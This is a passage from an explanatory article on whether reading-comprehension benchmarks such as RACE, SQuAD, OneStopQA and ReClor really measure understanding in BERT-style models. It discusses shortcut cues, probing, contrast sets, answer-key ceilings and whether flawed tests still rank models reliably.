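Without the passage, people preferred the unsupported distractor more strongly than RoBERTa did, perhaps because it often appeals to general knowledge. People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 12% of the questions, and as on RACE, this overlap was no larger than chance would predict. Berzak and colleagues suspect RoBERTa was using regularities in the wording that people can't easily spot.

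Human error doesn't excuse BERT's worst results, because the distractors that mislead people are sensible sentences, whereas BERT preferred a scrambled sentence to the right answer in most MCScript items. Nobody has measured how people do on those items, but it is hard to imagine a competent reader making the same choice. It therefore seems correct to assume that a system that understood the text wouldn't be fooled by the scrambled sentences.

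OneStopQA also provides some of the best evidence that a relative of BERT can do more than match words. RoBERTa scored 85.6% on it after training only on RACE, so it could not have learned the habits of the OneStopQA writers. The sliding-window rule scored 26.7%, barely above chance, and an older neural reading model scored 30.2%. When Berzak and colleagues removed the sentences containing the answer and retrained RoBERTa without them, its accuracy fell to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above its score with no passage. Nearly everything RoBERTa gained from the passage came from the sentences a person would need. Keywords could help a model find those sentences but are less help in telling the correct answer from a misreading of them. RoBERTa chose the correct answer almost ten times as often as the misreading.

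### What BERT encodes and what it uses

Research on BERT's internals raises another objection to the argument. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) summarizes evidence that BERT's internal vectors carry information about subject-verb agreement, which words depend on which, and who did what to whom. Si and colleagues themselves cite a study in which some of BERT's attention heads corresponded to syntax and coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing). We would not expect a model that only matches keywords to encode any of these relationships.

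Much of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the grammar of one or two words or phrases using only their vectors. For example, in "the Met is closing soon", only the neighboring words show that "Met" is a noun. If a probe can identify it as a noun from the vector for "Met" alone, BERT must have added information from the context to that vector.

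Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, tried such probes on the smaller version of BERT before and after fine-tuning on SQuAD. They also fine-tuned it on SQuAD with random noun phrases as the answers, and tried a program that doesn't use BERT. The program looks up each test case among the training cases and, if it isn't there, picks a label at random, weighted by how common each label is.

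| Source of the predictions | SQuAD score (F1) | Coreference | Who did what to whom | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | – | 81.2 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD | 81.9 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 95.3 |
| BERT fine-tuned on random answers | 7.4 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| Lookup without BERT | – | 78.1 | 44.5 | 88.7 |

The coreference probe scored 81%, only about three points higher than the lookup program. Most pairs in its test set don't refer to the same thing, so always answering "no" is right 78.3% of the time. The probe's score is therefore very weak evidence that BERT's vectors carry information about coreference. The evidence that they carry information about who did what to whom is much stronger, because the probe for that scored 37 points higher than the lookup program.

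Probe scores are also a poor guide to how well a model answers questions. BERT fine-tuned on random answers could hardly answer any SQuAD questions, yet it lost only two to six points on these three probes. The same pattern appeared on Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference resolution. A fully fine-tuned BERT got an F1 score of 69.5 on it, while a model that kept BERT's pretrained parameters fixed and trained only the last layer got 10.2. Their coreference probe scores were 83.1 and 81.7, respectively.

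Ray Choudhury and colleagues traced part of this to the imbalance in the test set. On pairs that do refer to the same thing, the best fine-tuned model scored 13 points higher than the original BERT, although its overall gain was only two points. The best models had trained on Quoref. Fine-tuning had apparently improved what BERT encodes about coreference after all, but the usual probe score did not show most of the improvement.

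Even a perfect probe would show only that BERT's representations contain the information. BERT chooses among the options using the product of two vectors, *v* and *h*ₖ, and *h*ₖ can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect this product. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something and see whether the answers change.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models* by training BERT on SQuAD while blocking attention among the passage's tokens. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 80.7% to 34.4%, averaged over five runs. Blocking attention among the question's tokens lowered it only to 76.4%.

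BERT clearly doesn't treat a passage as a list of separate words, at least on SQuAD. But the connections it needs between words aren't necessarily grammatical, because a model that looks for a name near the question's words also has to relate the words of the passage to one another. Pham and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa's attention heads suggests that matching similar words can be a large part of what such connections do.

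### What kind of understanding?

Part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. It can mean an ability, so that a reader who reliably answers questions about texts understands them. It can also mean arriving at the answers in a certain way, which rules out lucky guesses and tricks. Or it can mean connecting words with the things in the world they refer to.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein combine the first two. They say a system has human-level competence at a task if it does the task correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant, and continues to do so on new material that wouldn't trouble such a speaker. Their definition allows for patterns that people haven't noticed, as long as people would accept them as relevant afterward, which would rule out the length of an answer option.

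Si and colleagues' attacks are relevant to all three conditions. They show that BERT's ability breaks down on strange input, and they give some evidence that it relies on matching words. Most people would say that one scrambled line at the end of a passage shouldn't trouble a real reader. The passage-free scores are mainly evidence about the dataset, because they show that a model can pass without meeting the condition about relevant information.

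Bender and Koller are concerned with the connection between words and the world. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as finding the communicative intent that goes with it, where intents are about things outside language. A model that only learns to predict text is trained on many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it has no way to learn how the two are related.

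They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting their replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the speaker and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

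None of the experiments on BERT can settle whether this is right. The octopus might do very well on a multiple-choice reading test, where both the evidence and the answers are text. Its mistakes wouldn't prove that it lacks understanding either, since people who know what a stick is also misread passages. Bender and Koller cite Niven and Kao's results as a warning about apparent reasoning, but their main argument is theoretical and would apply just as much to a BERT that scored 100% on RACE.

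The main question is whether text contains enough information about the world for a model to work out the relation. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice in such situations, so the failure wasn't permanent. But they don't clearly show that text alone is enough, because their training usually also includes human ratings and often images.

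### Edits that change the answer

Changing the passage so that a different option becomes correct tests understanding, as an ability or a way of reading, more directly than scrambling does. For example, if the passage said that Jenny "hates her job, so she stays at home to cook the meals", the correct option would change from C, "she doesn't have a job", to D, "she doesn't want to work". The word "job" would still be next to "Jenny", so a model that relies on this keyword would still choose C.

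Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such edits for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test item, most of which change the correct answer. One passage describes Tom as "now a dissolute alcoholic", and the model has to judge whether he is likely to drink every other night. The edited passage says instead that he keeps very healthy habits. Other edits change the question rather than the passage. Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits by hand, usually in one to three minutes each, and didn't select edits because they misled a particular model.

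An attack such as Si and colleagues' doesn't change the correct answer, so it catches a model that changes its answer when it shouldn't. A contrast set catches a model that fails to change its answer when it should. The table gives the results, in percent, for five reading datasets. The last column is the share of contrast sets in which the model got the original and every variation right.

| Dataset | Model | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
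|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (F1) | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (exact match) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO (exact match) | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

All the models lost between 15 and 26 points. Human scores fell by less, from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. On DROP, where many questions are about numbers or the order of events, the BERT-based model did much worse when the edit changed the order of events (47.3) than when it added a step of reasoning (67.5). The original questions usually follow the order of the paragraph, so the model could often have answered them correctly without working out what happened first.

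The BoolQ result is better than it looks. Each set has nearly five variations on average. If RoBERTa's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got only about 17% of the sets completely right. It got 59%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a minority of sets, and it followed the edits in most of the others.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein tested BERT-large itself, fine-tuned to mark answers in a text. One Quoref passage quotes the composer Górecki saying he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. They edited the passage so that a nephew named Mike Wazowski had the aunt instead. BERT-large's F1 score was 86.2 on original items and 50.8 on 100 passages edited in this way. RoBERTa's fell from 92.0 to 70.7. There are no human scores for these passages, but BERT-large's drop is several times larger than the human drop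 on Gardner and colleagues' version of Quoref.

A program that simply looked for a suitable name in the sentence most like the question got an F1 score of at most 21.5 on Quoref. BERT-large got 71.9, so BERT must have had some better method, although it often failed when the passage changed.

BERT did far better on questions that compare two things, such as which of two films came out earlier. When the researchers changed "earlier" to "later" in the questions, BERT-large's score fell only from 98.9 to 93.1. A model that ignored the word would have named the same film both times and got almost all the edited questions wrong.

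Gardner and colleagues warn that passing such a test doesn't prove that a model has the ability, because nobody can write every possible variation. For example, the film questions used "earlier" and "later", which were both in BERT's training data. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues used opposites that were not in the training data, BERT-large scored only 68.7, while guessing between the two films would score about 50.

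## What do the results mean for the validity of the benchmarks?

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies to reading comprehension for the same reason. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

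Judging a reading test requires a definition of reading. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, borrow one from psychology with three levels: understanding the words and grammar, understanding the separate statements and the links between them, and forming a coherent picture of the whole situation. In one MCTest story, a princess climbs out of a tower and wanders into a forest while her mother sleeps. Asking who climbed out tests only the lowest level, while asking what would have happened if the mother had been awake tests the highest. They think existing datasets rarely test the highest level. A test without shortcuts could therefore still be a poor test of reading if all its questions were at the lowest level.

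Critics of reading benchmarks make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **A model could pass the test without reading.** A single model that does well without the passage is enough to prove this. It doesn't matter how other models work.
- **A particular model does pass it that way.** Passage-free scores can't show this. Researchers have to change the passage so that the answer changes, and see whether that model follows.
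- **A high score doesn't predict how well a model reads elsewhere.** To check this, researchers have to give the same models other reading tests.

None of these implies the others. In the SAT debate, students who could have guessed an answer may still have read the passage. A model that relies on word overlap will also do well on any other test where word overlap is enough to find the answer.

### Scores on other datasets

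In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested the prediction claim with the smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned it separately on five datasets and tested each model on all five. The questions come from crowdworkers (SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and NewsQA), trivia websites (TriviaQA) and Google searches (Natural Questions). The model has to mark the answer in a text or decide that the text doesn't contain one. The table gives F1 scores.

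| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Every model did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than the model trained on that dataset. Sen and Saffari calculated that the average gap was 17.2 points for the SQuAD model and 36.9 for the QuAC model. Some of the better transfer scores are less impressive than they look. The TriviaQA model scored 49.8 on SQuAD, but the SQuAD model scored 49.5 on the same dataset without seeing any questions. Many questions in this version of SQuAD have no answer in the paragraph, so a model can earn a lot of points by declining to answer.

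Poor reading is only one possible reason for the gaps. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and two in TriviaQA, so a model that has learned to mark short answers will lose points on QuAC even when it finds the right sentence. How the data is prepared also matters, since QuAC's questions come from conversations and Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), a BERT trained on SQuAD scored 56.2 on QuAC and 35.6 on TriviaQA, whereas Sen and Saffari's SQuAD model did much better on TriviaQA than on QuAC.

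Good transfer does not prove that a model understands the passage either, because part of what transferred was probably a shortcut based on word overlap. The more words a question shared with the passage, the more of the five models answered it correctly. When a question had no answer, fewer models identified it as unanswerable if the overlap was large.

The evidence on RACE is more favorable. After training only on RACE, RoBERTa did slightly better on OneStopQA than on RACE. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also cites an experiment in which first training the smaller BERT on RACE raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 81.2% on MC500 and from 63.2% to 70.2% on DREAM. Crowdworkers wrote MC500, so the habits of Chinese exam writers are unlikely to explain the gain there.

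### Questions without a single right answer

A test can also be invalid because its answer key is wrong. Berzak and colleagues asked people online whether each of 648 RACE questions had exactly one correct answer. All three judges said no for 18.3% of them, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. The rate was 22.5% in the high-school part of RACE and 8.0% in the middle-school part. Lai and colleagues had put the figure for RACE as a whole at 5.5%.

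From these judgments, Berzak and colleagues estimated the highest score that reading alone could produce. They counted each valid question as 1 and each invalid question as 1 divided by the average number of options that the judges considered correct, which is roughly the chance of picking the official answer from those options. The estimated limit was 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA. Twelve students in the laboratory came close to both limits, scoring 84.7% on RACE and 95.3% on OneStopQA.

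Near such a ceiling, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better reading. A perfect reader who chose at random among the defensible options would score about 89% on RACE. To do better, a model has to agree with the exam writers on questions where the text supports more than one option. It could do this by luck, by having seen the answers in its training data, or by learning which kinds of option these writers tend to mark as correct. ALBERT's 86.0% in 2020 was already above the students' score, so small improvements beyond that were weak evidence of better reading.

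The exact ceiling is doubtful, though. The students gave only 216 answers to RACE questions, so the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. In the AdvRACE study, professional annotators made no mistakes on a sample of 50 unaltered questions, after setting aside at most one as unanswerable. If the true ceiling were 88.8%, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row would be about 0.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored above the ceiling, at 96.3%, although its training data may have included RACE. So many of the rejected questions probably do have an answer a careful reader can identify.

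In a later audit of the high-school test questions, Zyrianova and colleagues found that only 200 of 3,424 questions about the content of a passage had no fault in the passage, question or options. The problem is smaller than this count implies, because the faults include stray spaces and punctuation errors, which hardly affect the answer. The fault most likely to produce two right answers, an overlap in meaning between options, appeared in 283 questions, or 8%.

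### Distractors with fixed roles

The most direct repair is to write better questions, as Berzak and colleagues did for OneStopQA, which uses three fixed kinds of distractor. For example, one paragraph describes a dispute in Bolivia over chewing coca leaves, and the question asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The correct answer is to regulate international drugs policy. The distractor based on a misreading is to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca. The one drawn from another part of the passage is to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, and the one with no support in the passage is to negotiate extradition agreements.

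The writers also kept the options similar in length. If one option had to stand out in its phrasing, the correct one was supposed to do so no more often than any of the others. They then tested the questions on people and reconsidered any that more than 60% of them guessed correctly before reading the passage.

On OneStopQA, RoBERTa scored 37.2% without the passage, keeping 20% of its above-chance accuracy, about half as much as on RACE. Most of what it kept comes from the answer options, since it scored 34.7% from those alone. It might have learned more cues with more training data, because OneStopQA has only 486 different questions.

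Questions like these take a lot of work to write and test a narrow part of reading. Each OneStopQA question concerns a single paragraph of roughly 110 to 140 words, and the guidelines discourage questions that need speculation or much outside knowledge. The benchmark is a good test of whether a reader has understood a few sentences, but not of whether the reader can follow a long story.

### Sorting easy items from hard ones

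It takes less work to keep an existing dataset and report scores separately for the items that simple methods can't solve. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) did this for 12 datasets in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*. They called an item hard if a reading model got it wrong when given only the first two words of the question, and the correct answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. On RACE, 59% of the items were hard, and the model's accuracy was 42.7% on all items but 23.5% on the hard ones.

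The method itself causes part of that drop. A model that ignored everything after the second word would score zero on its own hard items, because the sorting had removed every item it got right. On MCTest, the real model scored 4.3% on the hard items, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Checking by hand, Sugawara and colleagues still found that hard questions more often required outside knowledge or information from several sentences. They warned that just discarding the easy items could introduce new biases, and recommended using the two checks while writing questions.

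Yu and colleagues trained five models four times each on only the answer options of ReClor, whose items come from graduate admission exams. They counted a test item as easy if at least one model got it right in all four runs, which put 440 of the 1,000 test items in the easy group. The table gives accuracy in percent on complete items, except in the first row.

| Reader | All items | Easy | Hard |
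|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, options only | 42.4 | 69.3 | 21.3 |
| BERT-base | 47.3 | 71.6 | 28.2 |
| BERT-large | 49.8 | 72.0 | 32.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Sorting the items into easy and hard worked fairly well. Giving BERT-large the passage and question raised its accuracy by 11 points on the hard items and by less than three on the easy ones. The students seemed to find the easy items harder. They answered only 100 questions in all, so that difference could be chance, but the cues that helped the models evidently didn't help people much. Training on RACE first helped RoBERTa most on the hard items, where cues in the options help least, so it must have learned more from RACE than how exam writers phrase correct options.

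Yu and colleagues required four correct runs to exclude lucky guesses. If the runs were independent, about four items per model would still pass by luck. But runs of the same model share their pretraining and their training questions, so they tend to make the same lucky guesses, and the easy group probably contains more lucky items than that. Sorting also removed items from the hard group where cues point to the right option and kept those where they point to a wrong one, so scores on the hard group will understate how well a model reads if it uses both cues and the passage.

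Sorting also removes only the cues that the sorting models can find. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and GoldenSwag is a filtered version meant to have fewer such cues. Models not trained on the options guessed less accurately on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a small language model fine-tuned on the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

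### Questions that defeat a hurried reader

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used people rather than models to identify hard questions. Paid writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, wrote questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens. Five people then saw each question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and got five more seconds to answer. Others read the whole text without a time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers agreed on an answer. Half of the 6,737 questions were hard, and the writers earned a bonus for them.

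Careful readers scored 93.5% on all the questions and 89.1% on the hard ones, while the best model in 2021 scored 55.4% and 46.7%. A computer can search a long text much faster than a person, so a person's failure to answer a question in 40 seconds doesn't prove that keyword matching would fail. But choosing the option with the most words from the text scored only 26.6%, so at least the simplest matching doesn't work.

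The time limit was less effective against guessing. The best model without the text scored 43.3% on all the questions and 38.2% on the hard ones. With extracts from the text, the same model scored 55.4% and 46.1%, so without the text it kept about 60% of its above-chance accuracy on both sets. The share is high largely because models of that time made poor use of long texts, but it also shows that sorting questions by how hurried readers answer them doesn't ensure that they require the passage. The questions are also expensive, at $9.10 each.

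### Flagging only the harmful shortcuts

High options-only accuracy can make a test look worse than it is if models work out the missing question and then answer it. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tries to separate this from cruder guessing. The program gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options, and asks each to choose one and guess the question. It flags the item if the models choose correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question.

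Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. Only the first reason would lead to a flag. Liusie and colleagues' effective number of options can't be used to tell these reasons apart, because it only measures how certain a model is.

Under this rule, BenchMarker flagged only 6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, even though options-only accuracy was 83%. The 6% is approximate because GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judgments only 82% of the time. As with the reasoning traces discussed earlier, a matching question also doesn't prove that the model inferred it before choosing an option.

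A low count doesn't rule out other cues either. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, and it scored 83% on a revised TruthfulQA with two options per question, where chance is 50%. BenchMarker's models had no such training, so they couldn't learn what correct options in that dataset have in common.

RACE was not among the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues checked, and their rule would be too lenient for it. Inferring a science question from the answer choices and answering it shows some knowledge of science, but a model can do the same with a reading question without having read the passage. For a reading test, the checking models should get the question as well as the choices, and any correct answer without the passage should count against the item.

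BenchMarker also checks benchmarks against 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions, and it found that attempts to fix a benchmark can introduce new flaws. For example, a language model wrote the additional distractors in MMLU-Pro. The share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The official answer is "zero", but the new distractor "does not change" is also correct. A second correct option lowers accuracy without making the item a better test.

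### Taking the options away

If the answer options cause the problem, a test can omit them. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then compares that answer with the official one.

The first test used MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. Marking methods were scored on how well they agreed with the exact check on each problem, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Marking the same problems as multiple choice reached 0.26, and 85% of the disagreements were problems that the tested model got right only with options. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the official solution and 0.98 with it.

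Choosing an answer and producing one are different tasks, and Chandak and colleagues treat producing one as the standard. The 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that anyone marked the multiple-choice answers wrongly. Their standard makes sense for mathematics, but in a reading test, recognizing which of four statements agrees with a passage is a large part of what examiners want to measure.

Answer matching is also impossible for many questions. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond because they were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. RACE would have the same problem with questions such as "What is the text mainly about?" The Jenny question would still work, since "she has no job" is easy to match with the official answer.

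Removing the options from the remaining questions makes guessing much harder, as the OLMo models' low scores on SQuAD without the paragraph showed. But a model can still match keywords in the passage, as BiDAF did when it answered "Jeff Dean" on SQuAD, which has no options.

### Can a flawed test still rank models?

Most people use benchmarks to compare models, and inflated scores are acceptable for that purpose as long as they are inflated for every model. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared how 32 question-answering benchmarks ranked 20 ways of building and training a model. The benchmarks written by people produced similar rankings, even when their passages and questions were very different.

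Other results also suggest that a model's score on one dataset can be a good guide to whether it will do better than other models on another, even though Sen and Saffari showed that it is a poor guide to the score itself. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), twelve models that ranked between 62nd and 103rd on SQuAD lost 2.8 to 6.5 points on newly collected questions, but none moved more than five places. The four AdvRACE attacks lowered the scores of BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT by 12 to 43 points but never changed their order.

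In BenchMarker, removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten language models. Removing the same number of items at random did not change it either, so this comparison could hardly have detected an effect. Removing items that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by two places, which was more than random removal did.

Changing the format can matter more. When Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching on the same questions, the rankings of several models changed significantly. Some small commercial chat models rose, while some open models that had done well on multiple choice fell. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the result may not hold for reading comprehension, but it shows that a model's ranking can depend on the answer options.

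Agreement between tests is also limited evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Liu and colleagues found that even program-generated benchmarks, such as fill-in-the-blank questions, ranked the models much as the human-written ones did. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it also suggests that the common ranking may reflect something more general than reading, such as pretraining quality, or cues that all the benchmarks share.

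Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, its comparisons between models and people may still be unreliable, because people and models don't benefit from the same cues. On ReClor, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the RoBERTa with extra RACE training rank in the same order on the easy and the hard items. But the RoBERTa with RACE training beat the graduate students on the whole test, 65.1% to 63.0%, while trailing them by 13 points on the hard items.
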